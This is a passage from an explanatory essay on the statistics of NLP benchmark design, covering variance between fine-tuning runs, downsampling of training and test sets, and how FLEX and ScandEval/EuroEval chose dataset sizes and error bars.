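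Some runs fail altogether. On RTE, another entailment task, 48% of runs scored below 55%, close to guessing, when the optimiser left out a correction step. Restoring the step greatly reduced the variation. If half the runs score 15 points lower than the rest, this is enough to make s about 7.5 points. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports spreads of 4.5 and 7.9 points on RTE, and 3.9 and 3.8 on MRPC, a paraphrase task, over 25 runs with each of two earlier training recipes.

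With the second recipe, the average run on RTE scored 65.3% and the best scored 74.4%. Comparing one method's best run with another's average could therefore show a 9-point lead even if the methods were equally good. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that practitioners often train many times and keep the run with the best validation score. They recommend stopping at five or ten runs, because beyond that the selection starts to overfit the validation set and test scores get worse.

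Variation between runs was still a problem several years later. In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples from each of seven datasets, with 20 runs per setting, and found large variation without countermeasures. It also affected methods that train only a small part of the model. The best existing remedy was to train ten models and combine their predictions by majority vote. Their own method trains a single model, splits it into several noisy copies and combines the copies' predictions in the same way. It worked better and used a fraction of the computation. Such a remedy lowers s, but it also changes the method under test, so a fair comparison has to apply it to both methods being compared.

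### Evidence that less training data can be enough

Cutting the training set may do little harm if accuracy has already levelled off. In *Diversity, Density, and Homogeneity*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on random subsets of two datasets, SST-2 and Snips. SST-2 has 67,350 training examples. Snips has 13,084 spoken commands and two tasks, recognising what the speaker wants and picking out details such as a destination.

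| Share of training set kept | SST-2 accuracy | Snips, intent accuracy | Snips, details (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 96.1 |
| 50% | 93.0% | 98.9% | 94.4 |
| 30% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 93.7 |
| 20% | 91.7% | 96.4% | 92.6 |
| 10% | 90.7% | 87.2% | 89.1 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that accuracy on SST-2 held until they cut the training set to a fifth, but their experiment could easily have missed a loss of 1 point. Nine of their ten SST-2 scores are exact multiples of 1/872, so they probably tested on its validation set, which has 872 examples. The drop at a fifth of the data would then be 8 examples. For models this accurate, the GLUE regression predicts about 6% disagreement, which makes the smallest detectable gap about 2.2 points even without any variation between runs.

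The Snips results show that how much data is enough depends on what the dataset is used for. Intent accuracy stayed level as the training set was cut to 30% of its full size, but the F1 score for extracting details from the same commands began to fall almost from the first cut. At 30%, it had dropped from 96.1 to 93.7.

A more drastic cut comes from Mishra and Sachdeva (2020), in *Do We Need to Create Big Datasets to Learn a Task?* They used SNLI, which has about 550,000 pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and chose the training examples in three steps:

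1. They added random examples, 5,000 at a time, until test accuracy stopped rising, which gave a set of 20,000.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on parts of this set and recorded how often these got each remaining example right.
3. They shortlisted the most predictable examples and repeatedly deleted the ones among them with the lowest values on a data-quality index.

RoBERTa scored 89.64% when trained on the full dataset and 84.69% when trained on a random 20,000 examples. Training on 15,000 examples kept from those 20,000 raised the score to 88.95%, and training on 5,000 chosen from the same 20,000 gave 87.47%. Mishra and Sachdeva infer that some examples interfere with learning and that removing them helps.

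Unstable or insufficient training is at least as likely an explanation. On a random 5,000 examples, RoBERTa scored 36.8%, barely better than guessing among three answers. BERT scored 67.5% after longer training on only 1,000 examples of MNLI, which has the same three answers. Accuracy on SNLI also fell from 84.7% to 81.0% when the random set grew from 20,000 to 25,000. In a follow-up, *A Proposal to Study "Is High Quality Data All We Need?"*, Mishra and Arunkumar (2022) planned to raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 0.000001 to 0.00001. If the first experiments used the lower rate, the models trained on random sets may have needed more training rather than better examples. With proper training, a model might have done about as well on a random 15,000 examples as on the chosen ones.

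The small loss against the full dataset is hard to measure. SNLI has nearly 10,000 test examples, so the standard error of the 0.7-point gap between the two trained models is about 0.3 points. If s, the standard deviation between training runs, is 0.5 points, the lowest value in the table of BERT runs, the standard error for one run of each model rises to about 0.8 points. The full dataset also gave better results on eight of ten measures from three other test sets, by up to 5.7 points. Test accuracy guided the choice of 20,000, so the test set was not entirely separate from training.

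Selecting examples this way doesn't save labelling work either, because people had already labelled all 550,000. Mishra and Arunkumar acknowledge this and call the SNLI results preliminary. They propose giving annotators feedback on quality while they write, so they produce a small, good dataset from the start.

Older models seem to have needed more data. *Learning Semantic Textual Similarity from Conversations* (2018) describes a model trained on Reddit conversations and varying shares of SNLI, then tested on judging how similar two sentences are. The model's results mostly levelled off after 40% of SNLI, or about 228,000 examples.

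### Checking rankings as well as scores

Even when one model's learning curve is flat, another model may still be improving with more data, so cutting the training set could change how they compare. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also checked rankings in *OmniEEG-Bench*, which tests ten models that interpret EEG recordings (measurements of electrical activity in the brain) on 58 tasks. They kept at most 40 samples per person and class, and drew the training, validation and test sets from these.

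Across 15 random subsamples of each size from two sleep datasets, accuracy levelled off at about 40 training samples per class for each person, and the variation between subsamples also shrank. This cut is milder than it sounds, because one of the datasets has 57 people and five sleep stages, so as many as 11,400 samples could remain. The order of the models was largely the same on the full datasets and on three cut versions.

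Both checks used linear probing, in which researchers freeze a model and train only a simple classifier on its output. Linear probing needs little data, so it is the method least likely to be affected by a cut. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole models instead, the rankings changed substantially, and BrainOmni, which led under linear probing, fell out of the top three. They fine-tuned on the cut data, but the ranking check covered only linear probing. A model with many adjustable values may well gain more from the removed samples than a frozen one.

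Even under linear probing, most models stopped improving on a dataset of emotions and another of imagined movements once they had 5% of the training data, but some, including BrainOmni, continued to improve. Cutting the training set to 5% would have hidden that advantage.

### How FLEX divided its computing budget

Training sets can also be tiny by design, as in few-shot learning. Because the result depends heavily on which training examples a model gets, benchmarks use many "episodes", each with its own small training set and its own test examples. With a fixed budget, a benchmark can use many episodes with few test examples each, or fewer episodes with more test examples.

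Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, used simulation to choose between these options. Their benchmark has 12 test datasets and two kinds of episode: few-shot ones with one to five training examples per class, and zero-shot ones with none. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They timed their own model. Training took 95 to 98 seconds per few-shot episode on one graphics processor (GPU), and setting up a zero-shot episode took 1 to 3 seconds. Each test example added a small fraction of a second.
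2. For budgets from 24 to 84 GPU-hours and between 5 and 150 episodes, they worked out how many test examples per episode they could afford.
3. They simulated results for each combination. Every episode got its own true accuracy, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, and then a right or wrong answer for each test example.
4. From each simulated benchmark they calculated a 95% bootstrap interval, and noted its width and whether it contained the true overall accuracy. They did this 1,000 times per combination, for accuracies from 30% to 95%.
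5. They ruled out combinations whose intervals missed the true value too often, and looked for the narrowest intervals among the rest.

A short formula shows the trade-off. With E episodes, D test examples in each, accuracy p and a standard deviation σ between episodes,

standard error ≈ √((σ² + p(1 − p)/D)/E).

More test examples shrink only the second term, while more episodes shrink both. But each episode costs about 98 seconds before the model answers anything. A budget of 48 GPU-hours leaves 4 hours, or 14,400 seconds, for each dataset. If a test example costs 0.13 seconds for the few-shot and zero-shot settings together, E × (98 + 0.13 × D) has to equal 14,400. (The paper prints the time per example as "0.7–0.11" seconds, but only about 0.07 per setting fits its totals.) For a model with 70% accuracy, this gives:

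| Episodes | Test examples per episode | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21,000 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 2,900 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 1,100 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 470 | 0.57 |
| 120 | 170 | 0.56 |
| 140 | 40 | 0.76 |

Using five episodes spends almost the entire budget on measuring five training sets very precisely. The error falls as episodes are added, but it has risen again by 140 because so little of the budget remains for testing. It barely changes between 90 and 120 episodes.

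The intervals also have to be reliable. Bragg and colleagues found that it took more than 60 episodes to bring the intervals' coverage within 1 percentage point of the intended 95%, whatever the budget. The spread between episodes determines the width of the interval, and a few episodes give a poor estimate of that spread. A rough calculation suggests that a bootstrap interval from five episodes would contain the true value only about 85% of the time. Earlier studies had used 1, 5 or 10 episodes, and another had used 1,000, which at 98 seconds each would take 27 GPU-hours per dataset before any testing.

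The smallest budget whose best combination had more than 60 episodes was 36 GPU-hours. Raising it to 48 narrowed the intervals by 13%, and further increases narrowed them by another 9%, 7% and 5%. Because of these diminishing returns, the researchers chose 48 hours, which allowed 90 episodes with about 470 test examples each. The percentages match the square-root rule for 12-hour steps, if all of them are relative to the width at 36 hours. The gains shrink gradually with no clear cutoff, so the choice of 48 was a judgement about how much computing other researchers would have available.

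Real episodes varied more than the simulation assumed. For the authors' own model, UniFew, the standard deviation between few-shot episodes exceeded 5 points on 11 of the 12 datasets and averaged about 8. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the best design under the formula is about 120 episodes with 160 test examples each. Its standard error would be about 8% smaller than that of the chosen design.

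The results also give a rough value of s for very small training sets. On SNLI, the standard deviation of UniFew's accuracy between episodes was 2.5 points without training examples and 9.5 points with one to five per class. Subtracting the zero-shot variance from the few-shot variance leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points, mostly due to training. The same calculation gives 10 points on MR, a set of film reviews. That is roughly ten times the spread for BERT after longer training on 1,000 examples.

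FLEX recovers some precision by giving every method the same episodes and publishing results for each episode, so researchers can run paired tests. However, episodes can share examples, so the intervals have the same weakness as other intervals computed from reused data.

### Are small training sets artificial?

Bowman and Dahl leave few-shot learning out of their proposals for better benchmarks because they think it makes tasks artificially difficult by withholding existing training data. They are interested in excellent performance on a task, and someone with that aim would collect more data. They accept, however, that success with few examples is clear evidence of success more generally.

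Their cost estimates support the view that small training sets are artificial for simple tasks. At their assumed rates, an example with one label costs about 44 cents, so going from 1,000 training examples to 10,000 costs roughly $4,000. Few companies would accept a much worse product to save that much. But for medical records or a language with few available annotators, a small training set may be all that anyone can get, and is then a realistic constraint.

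The main argument for small training sets is that they better show what a model learned in pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text that comes before fine-tuning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that pretraining should help most when the task itself supplies little data. With 500,000 examples, a model can learn much of what it needs from the task's own training set, so its score is a weaker measure of what it knew beforehand. Mishra and Sachdeva go further and argue that a pretrained model already has basic knowledge of the language and only needs to learn what labels such as "entailment" mean.

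In FLEX, Bragg and colleagues tested UniFew with and without an extra round of training on other tasks. The extra round raised average accuracy by 14.5 points when the model then got no examples of the new task, and by 8.6 points when it got a few. Earlier training made a bigger difference when there was less task data, which is some direct evidence that its contribution is easier to see with small training sets.

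The two sides care about different parts of the learning curve. In the example of methods A and B, a large training set mostly shows the limits, 8% and 12%, and a small one mostly shows how much data each method needs to approach them. A deliberately small training set is a sensible way to study pretraining but a poor way to choose a method for a task with plenty of data. Publishing scores at several training set sizes would serve both purposes with little extra training. If a team already trains on 100,000 examples, additional runs on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 add about a fifth to the training.

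### Models that get no training on the task

Many current evaluations prompt a language model without training it on the task. These evaluations have no training set to cut, and the term 2s²/R disappears from the variance of the gap, although answers can still vary from run to run.

Learning curves can still cross when such a model is compared with fine-tuned ones, because its own curve is flat while theirs fall. If its error is 15%, that is lower than the error of both A and B when they have 1,024 training examples, and higher than both when they have 100,000. The curves cross at about 1,840 examples for A and 2,500 for B. A claim that prompting is better than fine-tuning therefore means little unless it gives the size of the training set.

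The worked examples in a prompt are also a very small training set. A benchmark that shows every model the same five examples samples only one such set, which may happen to suit one model better than another. If the gap between two models varies by 1 point from one set to the next, the standard error of that gap can't fall below 1 point until evaluators try several sets. Bragg and colleagues cite research showing that results can depend on the choice of prompt and worked examples.

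Choosing a prompt can also use labelled data. If a developer tries 50 prompts on 500 labelled examples and keeps the best, those 500 have served as training data, even though the model never changed. Bragg and colleagues warn that tuning settings on extra data for each episode can greatly inflate scores, and FLEX supplies no validation data for its test tasks. A comparison of prompted models should state how many labelled examples were used to produce each prompt, and allow every model the same number.

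## Giving every task the same number of examples

*ScandEval* (Nielsen, 2023), a benchmark for the Scandinavian languages, uses 1,024 training examples, 256 validation examples and 2,048 test examples for every dataset. Models learn four tasks from these datasets: finding names in a text, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and answering questions about a passage.

### How ScandEval chose its sizes

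To choose the training size, Nielsen fine-tuned several models on shortened datasets for three of the four tasks and plotted their scores and training times. The paper says that 1,024 examples were "qualitatively found" to separate the models within a reasonable time. The choice was therefore based on reading plots, not on a calculation of statistical power.

The models in those plots were also easy to separate. Each was pretrained on a single language, and the languages included Arabic and Russian as well as Danish and Swedish. An Arabic model will do much worse than a Danish one on Danish tweets at almost any training size. The best models on the leaderboard are presumably much closer together, so the plots are weak evidence about whether 1,024 training examples can separate them. And if learning curves cross, the models may rank differently when trained on more than 1,024 examples.

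The plots didn't include question answering, and 1,024 examples turned out to be too few for that task. The full question-answering dataset has about 7,800 questions per language, including some that the passage doesn't answer. Nielsen left those out of the ScandEval version because they made the task too hard to learn from 1,024 examples. The cap therefore changed the task so that a model only has to find the answer in the passage, not decide whether there is one.

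Nielsen wanted the test sets to be as large as possible, and chose 2,048 examples because of the size of the smallest dataset. The validation sets have only 256 examples, to save time. ScandEval fixes the main settings in advance and uses the validation set to decide when to stop training. It stops when the validation loss has not improved for 90 steps of 32 examples, or about three passes through the training set. A validation set this small would be too noisy for choosing between similar settings, since the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points.

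### Error bars from ten runs

ScandEval fine-tunes each model ten times on each dataset with different random seeds. After each run, it scores the model on a bootstrap resample of the test set. The final score is the average of the ten. The paper prints its 95% interval as

average ± 1.96/(N − 1) × (sum of the N scores).

For ten scores that average 80%, this gives 80% plus or minus 174 points, so it must be a misprint. The intended formula is presumably the usual one, which uses deviations from the average:

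average ± 1.96 × √(Σ(scoreᵢ − average)²/(N − 1))/√N.

Even the corrected interval is too narrow for accuracy on new examples. Let s be the standard deviation between training runs, and let v = p(1 − p)/n be the variance due to the choice of n test examples. The ten scores scatter with a variance of about s² + v, so the formula gives a standard error of √((s² + v)/10). But all ten resamples come from the same 2,048 examples. If those happen to be easy, every score is too high, and averaging doesn't help. The real variance is

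v + (s² + v)/10.

With 80% accuracy and s = 1 point, the formula gives a standard error of 0.42 points, but the real one is 0.98. The formula makes the same mistake as treating resampled images as new data. Scoring every run on the full test set and using √(v + s²/10) would be better, and gives a standard error of 0.94 points here.

### From ScandEval to EuroEval

*Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) extended the benchmark to German, Dutch and English and to generative language models. The generative models get between 2 and 12 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training on all 1,024. Each of the ten runs uses a new selection.

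All 31 datasets in that version have 1,024 training and 256 validation examples, but seven have 1,024 test examples instead of 2,048. If two models disagree on 14% of examples, the smallest detectable gap is 2.3 points with 2,048 test examples and 3.3 points with 1,024, before counting variation between runs.

To rank models, Nielsen and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups of measurements with the scatter inside each group. The groups here are the two models' ten scores, so the test also overlooks the error that all ten share. Take two equally good models with 80% accuracy, 14% disagreement and s = 1 point. The test calls a gap of about 1 point significant, but the real standard error of the gap is also about 1 point. It would therefore declare one model better roughly 30% of the time. (Even with correct error bars the figure would be 10%, because the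 procedure sorts the models first and then runs a one-sided test at the 5% level.)

The project is now called EuroEval and covered 18 European languages as of October 2025, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, EuroEval's package page still cites the 2024 paper for the framework and links to the scripts that build each dataset. EuroEval still uses the old sizes at least in part, since the Icelandic grammar dataset that Ingimundarson and colleagues sampled had 1,024 training examples. But some datasets have too few examples for those sizes. The Icelandic part of Belebele, a reading test that EuroEval also supports, has only 900 questions.

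### The case for equal sizes

Scores in different languages are easier to compare when the training sets are the same size. If Danish had 1,024 training examples and Swedish had 10,000, method A from the learning-curve example would have an error rate of 17.4% in Danish and 11.0% in Swedish, even if the two languages were equally hard. Cutting the Swedish set to 1,024 examples would remove that difference.

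This argument doesn't apply to test sets, because their size affects only the error bars. Equal sizes also don't make the datasets equally hard. ScandEval's Danish sentiment data are tweets and its Swedish data are customer reviews, so a difference in scores may have nothing to do with the languages. Nielsen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting how far each model scores below the best one on a dataset, in standard deviations of the models' scores.

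Test sets of equal size do matter for that measure, because it counts a gap as zero unless the gap is significant under Welch's test. In the example with 80% accuracy and s = 1 point, a measured gap of 1.1 points is significant with 2,048 test examples but not with 1,024. Models would therefore look more alike in languages with small test sets.

A simpler argument is that equal sizes keep computing time predictable. Nielsen evaluated more than 100 models in about 1,000 hours on one type of graphics processor, an average of at most 10 hours per model. With ten runs on each of 14 datasets (Norwegian has two written forms, and two of the tasks use both), that is about 4 minutes per run. Someone who wants to add a model can estimate how long it will take, and adding another dataset won't greatly increase that time.

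Equal sizes can also prevent one tiny dataset from making an average less reliable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives all its datasets equal weight, although one has 40 examples and the public ones have more than 800. In the question-answering ranking, 24% of neighbouring models were distinguishable when it used only public datasets, but only 5% were when it also included the internal ones. For summarisation, the share fell from 26% to 18%.

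If a benchmark has two datasets of 40 and 800 examples, and single answers vary equally in both, the variance of the equally weighted average is proportional to (1/40 + 1/800)/4. A benchmark with one dataset of about 152 examples would be equally precise. If the team had collected 420 examples for each dataset, the average would be as precise as one from a single dataset of 840. Cutting the larger dataset to 40 would instead reduce the precision to that of 80 examples. Precision is therefore a reason to collect equal numbers of examples, but not to delete any.

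### Large test sets lose the most

Card and colleagues estimate that the 390,965 test examples of QQP, the GLUE task about duplicate questions, are enough to detect a gap of 0.11 points between two models. With ScandEval's 2,048 examples, the smallest detectable gap would be about 1.6 points.

The table shows four GLUE tasks under the same cap, with disagreement rates estimated from Card and colleagues' regression. The last column gives the power to detect a gain equal to the average past gain with 2,048 examples.

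| Task | Full test set | Detectable gap, full set (points) | Detectable gap, 2,048 examples | Average past gain | Power for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 3.89 | over 99% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 97% |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 45% |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 10% |

All four tasks now have the same number of examples, but their power ranges from 10% to nearly 100%, because the disagreement rate d and the typical gap Δ differ between tasks. For equal power across tasks, each task's number of examples needs to be proportional to its d/Δ².

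Research on dependency parsing, the task of working out the grammatical relations between words, is also evidence against using a single size. *Enough is Enough* concludes that 5,000 tokens (roughly, words) are enough to rank parsers reliably when the test data differ sufficiently from the training data, and recommends 10,000 otherwise. For parsers tested in a language other than the one they were trained on, 2,000 tokens were enough. The study also makes the good point that money saved on annotation by using small test sets can pay for more languages or types of text. This doesn't apply to QQP, because its examples are already labelled.

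The cap on QQP does save computing time. At 1,000 examples a second, the ten passes that ScandEval's method would require take about an hour on the full test set and 20 seconds on 2,048 examples. An hour of testing is long for a small model that takes 4 minutes to train.

### Rare classes

Random downsampling can remove a class entirely. If a class makes up 0.1% of a large dataset, a random training set of 1,024 examples has a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²⁴) of containing none of that class. The chance is 77% for a validation set of 256 examples and 13% for a test set of 2,048. With ten such classes, the training set would lack three or four of them on average, and would contain all ten about 1% of the time.

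If downsampling removes a rare class from the training set, the model can't learn that label. A test set of 2,048 will contain about two examples of the class, so a model's success rate on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This hardly affects overall accuracy, but it can change macro-F1 considerably, because macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. Those two examples may count as much as a thousand examples of a common class.

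Stratified sampling guarantees that the class appears, but it still supplies only two examples. For a test set, it is better to oversample the class and correct the weights. In a dataset as large as QQP, a 0.1% class would have about 390 examples. An evaluator could keep all of them, add 1,658 random examples of the other classes, and calculate

accuracy = 0.001 × accuracy on the rare class + 0.999 × accuracy on the rest.

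For a model with 80% accuracy on both classes, the standard error for the rare class falls from 28 percentage points to 2, while the standard error of overall accuracy rises only from 0.88 points to 0.98.

ScandEval avoids some of this trouble by merging labels. The Swedish dataset for finding names originally had nine types of name, and Nielsen combined six of them, including animals, events and products, into a "miscellaneous" class so that all languages would share a common format. As a result, the benchmark can't show whether a model confuses an event with a product.

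### Equal counts and unequal content

A thousand tweets contain less text than a thousand film reviews, and the same number of bytes holds different amounts of content in different languages. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) measures this difference between languages for 1,155 languages. It compares texts with the same meaning and divides the number of bytes in each language by the number in English, a ratio it calls the byte premium.

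Burmese has a byte premium of 5.10, meaning that it takes 5.10 times as many bytes as English to express the same content. This is partly because the usual encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two or more for characters in other scripts. If a team cut its English and Burmese training corpora to 10 megabytes each, the Burmese one would hold about as much content as 2 megabytes of English. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

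It is less certain whether this affects how well models perform. Arnett and colleagues used the amount of training text per language to predict how well multilingual models do in each. Correcting for byte premiums improved the predictions, but not significantly (p = 0.13). The correction also matters more for pretraining text than for labelled datasets. In a classification test, every example gives one right or wrong answer however many bytes it takes up, so the standard error depends on the number of examples. If the examples are translations of the same sentences, giving each language the same number also gives each the same content.

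Differences in quality can be more serious. In a paper by Ingimundarson and colleagues, three of the authors checked samples of Icelandic benchmarks. In a machine-translated set of science questions that EuroEval supports, they judged only 20% of the examples valid and 37% severely flawed. In a human-translated test of common sense, they found no severely flawed examples. These shares are rough because the three often disagreed on some datasets.

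Suppose 37% of the questions in a test set give no indication of which model is better, but the models disagree on them as often as on the others. The expected gap between the models' scores, Δ, then shrinks to 63% of its true size. Since the number of examples needed is nearly proportional to 1/Δ², 2,048 questions from this test set are only as useful for comparing the models as about 0.63² × 2,048, or 810, sound ones. EuroEval keeps the results for that science set off its public leaderboard, but the quality of the available datasets still differs between languages. When EuroEval added Portuguese in 2025, three of the datasets were gold-standard and four were machine translations.

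### What an average over categories means

Taking the same number of questions from each category of a benchmark changes how much each category counts towards the overall score. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (Harada, Alba and Luque, 2026) tested six small models on 20 random questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, or 280 of 12,032 questions. Together with a similar cut to a mathematics benchmark, this reduced the estimated running time from about 200 days to 7.

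In the full benchmark, a subject with 1,300 questions counts more than three times as much as one with 400, but the two count equally when each gets the same number of examples. A model that scores 60% on the first subject and 30% on the second averages 52.9% over all 1,700 questions and 45% over the two subjects. Both averages are legitimate, but adding more questions to the equalised version doesn't make the second an estimate of the first. To estimate the first, the evaluator has to weight each subject's score by its original number of questions.

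Harada and colleagues defend their small sample by citing the *tinyBenchmarks* result for 100 selected MMLU questions. They drew their questions at random, so that result doesn't apply directly, but 280 random questions happen to have the same average error of about 2 points.

That is accurate enough for the paper's main purpose, measuring time, memory and energy, but not for ranking the models. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 28.2% and Mistral-7B 34.6%, a difference of 18 questions, which was not significant under McNemar's test. If the test was not corrected for multiple comparisons, one model must have been right and the other wrong on about 30% of questions or more. At 30%, the smallest detectable gap is 9 points over all 280 questions and 34 points within a subject of 20.

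### Published scores and available data

A downsampled dataset usually keeps its original name, so readers may wrongly compare scores on it with scores on the full dataset. Vanroy (2024), in *Fietje*, a paper about a Dutch language model, complains that ScandEval scores some tasks on only part of the test set and that this isn't always clear to leaderboard readers. Suppose a model gets 91% on all of QQP. Its score on a random 2,048 examples has a standard error of 0.63 points, which is more than the average past improvement of 0.36 points. A new model could therefore seem to beat the published record only because it was scored on fewer examples.

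Nielsen and colleagues also reduced the five sentiment labels of an English film-review dataset to three, which makes the task easier, so the new scores aren't comparable with older ones on the same dataset. Scores from models trained on 1,024 examples can't be compared with scores from models trained on the full set either. Adding a suffix to the dataset's name and publishing a list of the chosen examples would prevent most misunderstandings.

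Equal training sets also hide real differences between languages. Suppose Swedish has 100,000 labelled examples for a task and Faroese has 1,024, and method A, trained on all of the examples in each language, has an error rate of 8.9% in Swedish and 17.4% in Faroese. A benchmark that cuts Swedish to 1,024 examples reports 17.4% for both, although a Swedish company choosing a model will use all 100,000. The equal scores help evaluate the method, but they leave out the shortage of Faroese data, which may be the most useful thing to know for someone deciding where to spend money on annotation.

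### How to divide a fixed number of examples

If a team can afford a certain number of test examples in total, equal sizes are often close to the best division. Suppose a benchmark reports the average gap between two models over T tasks, with equal weights. Let dₜ be the disagreement rate on task t and nₜ its number of test examples. For small gaps,

variance of the average gap ≈ (1/T²) × Σ dₜ/nₜ.

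One more example for task t lowers dₜ/nₜ by about dₜ/nₜ². In the best division this saving is the same for every task, since otherwise the team could gain by moving an example from one task to another. So dₜ/nₜ² is constant, and

nₜ is proportional to √dₜ.

If examples for task t cost cₜ each, the saving per unit of money has to be the same for every task, so nₜ is proportional to √(dₜ/cₜ). Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation.

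Suppose two tasks have disagreement rates of 16% and 4%, and the team can run 4,000 examples in total, which all cost the same. The square roots of the rates are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first task should get twice as many examples as the second.

| Division | Task 1 (d = 16%) | Task 2 (d = 4%) | Standard error of the average gap (points) | Detectable gap, task 1 | Detectable gap, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
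| Equal sizes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Best for the average | 2,667 | 1,333 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same detectable gap | 3,200 | 800 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The best division lowers the standard error from 0.50 to 0.47 points, the same reduction as adding about 11% more examples with equal sizes. Even if one task's disagreement rate is ten times the other's, such as 20% and 2%, equal sizes waste only about a fifth of the examples. Teams rarely know the disagreement rates in advance, so equal sizes are a sensible default for new data. Equal sizes are also optimal if examples for task 1 cost four times as much as those for task 2, because √(0.16/4) equals √(0.04/1).

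The rule is for allocating a budget across tasks when the examples don't exist yet or are expensive to run. It is not a reason to discard examples that cost almost nothing to use. It also applies only to the average. A team that wants to draw conclusions about each task separately may prefer the sizes in the last row of the table, which make the detectable gap the same for every task and happen to give the same standard error for the average as equal sizes do.

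The same reasoning applies to training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points on one task and 1 point on another, and the runs cost the same, the first task should get four times as many runs as the second. ScandEval uses ten runs for every dataset.

### Balancing datasets in multi-task training

Researchers also even out dataset sizes when they train one model on many tasks at once, to stop the largest datasets from dominating what the model learns. The evidence on whether this works is irrelevant to how many test examples a comparison needs. It doesn't settle the question for ScandEval's training sets either, because ScandEval fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each dataset.

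Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Muppet*, trained models on about 50 datasets with 4.8 million examples in total. In early experiments they repeated examples from small datasets and dropped some from large ones to make the sizes more equal. This was consistently harmful, with severe overfitting and unstable training, so they kept the natural sizes. They add that the developers of T5, an earlier Google model, had found no form of resampling better than natural sizes.

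If half of training uses a dataset of 1,000 examples and the other half uses one of 1,000,000, the model sees each example in the small dataset a thousand times as often as each example in the large one, which can cause it to overfit the small dataset.

van der Goot, Üstün and colleagues (2020), in *Massive Choice, Ample Tasks (MACHAMP)*, got better results from a compromise. Their software makes each dataset's share of the training proportional to its size raised to a power α. With datasets of 100,000 and 1,000 examples, α = 1 keeps the natural ratio of 100 to 1, α = 0 makes the shares equal, and α = 0.5 gives a ratio of 10 to 1. The software draws a new selection for each pass, so the model still sees much of the large dataset over time.

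They tested α = 0.5 on GLUE and on a collection of parsing datasets in many languages. The parsing scores below are the percentage of words that the parser linked to the right word with the right relation.

| Training | Parsing, all datasets | Parsing, under 1,000 training sentences | Parsing, over 10,000 | GLUE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each dataset | 72.2 | 15.1 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
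| One model, natural sizes | 72.8 | 37.1 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
| One model, α = 0.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 80.3 | 81.9 |

Partial balancing helped the smallest parsing datasets a great deal and did not hurt the largest. On GLUE it recovered some of what joint training had lost, but separate models were still better. The parsing datasets all share one task, so what the model learns from a language with many examples can help it with a language that has few. GLUE's tasks differ from each other, as did many of those in *Muppet*. That may explain part of the conflict, along with the degree of balancing, since van der Goot and colleagues went only part of the way towards equal shares.

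### Alternatives to equal sizes

A benchmark can cap its largest datasets and leave the smaller ones whole. If two models disagree on 6% of examples in both RTE, with 3,000 test examples, and QQP, with 390,965, the full test sets give a standard error of 0.22 points for the average gap. Cutting both sets to 2,048 examples raises it to 0.38. Capping QQP at 30,000 and leaving RTE alone removes more than nine tenths of all the examples but raises the standard error only to 0.23, because nearly all of it comes from RTE. A gap of 0.4 points on QQP alone is still detectable, and ten passes through the capped set take 5 minutes at 1,000 examples a second.

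The cap should keep a random sample of the examples. Van der Goot and colleagues' software has an option that limits the number of training sentences, but it takes them from the top of the file. If the file is sorted by label or source, the first 1,024 sentences could all have the same label or source.

When testing takes little compute compared with training, there is little reason to downsample the test set. A leaderboard can use a fixed sample of 2,048 examples for quick checks during development and the full set for the scores it publishes. This keeps the published scores comparable with earlier work that used the same training data and labels.

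Weighting every task equally stops one dataset from dominating the average without deleting any examples. But equal weights give a tiny dataset a large share of the error, as *MÖVE* found. Weighting by the number of examples would solve that, though the 40-example dataset would then count for less than 5% of a two-dataset average, which may defeat the purpose of including it. It is probably better to report such a dataset separately until it has more examples.

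A benchmark can publish results for several training set sizes. A language with 16,384 training examples could have scores at 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384, while a language with 1,024 would have a score only at that size. Readers could compare the two languages at 1,024 examples and also see how much the first language gains from its additional examples.
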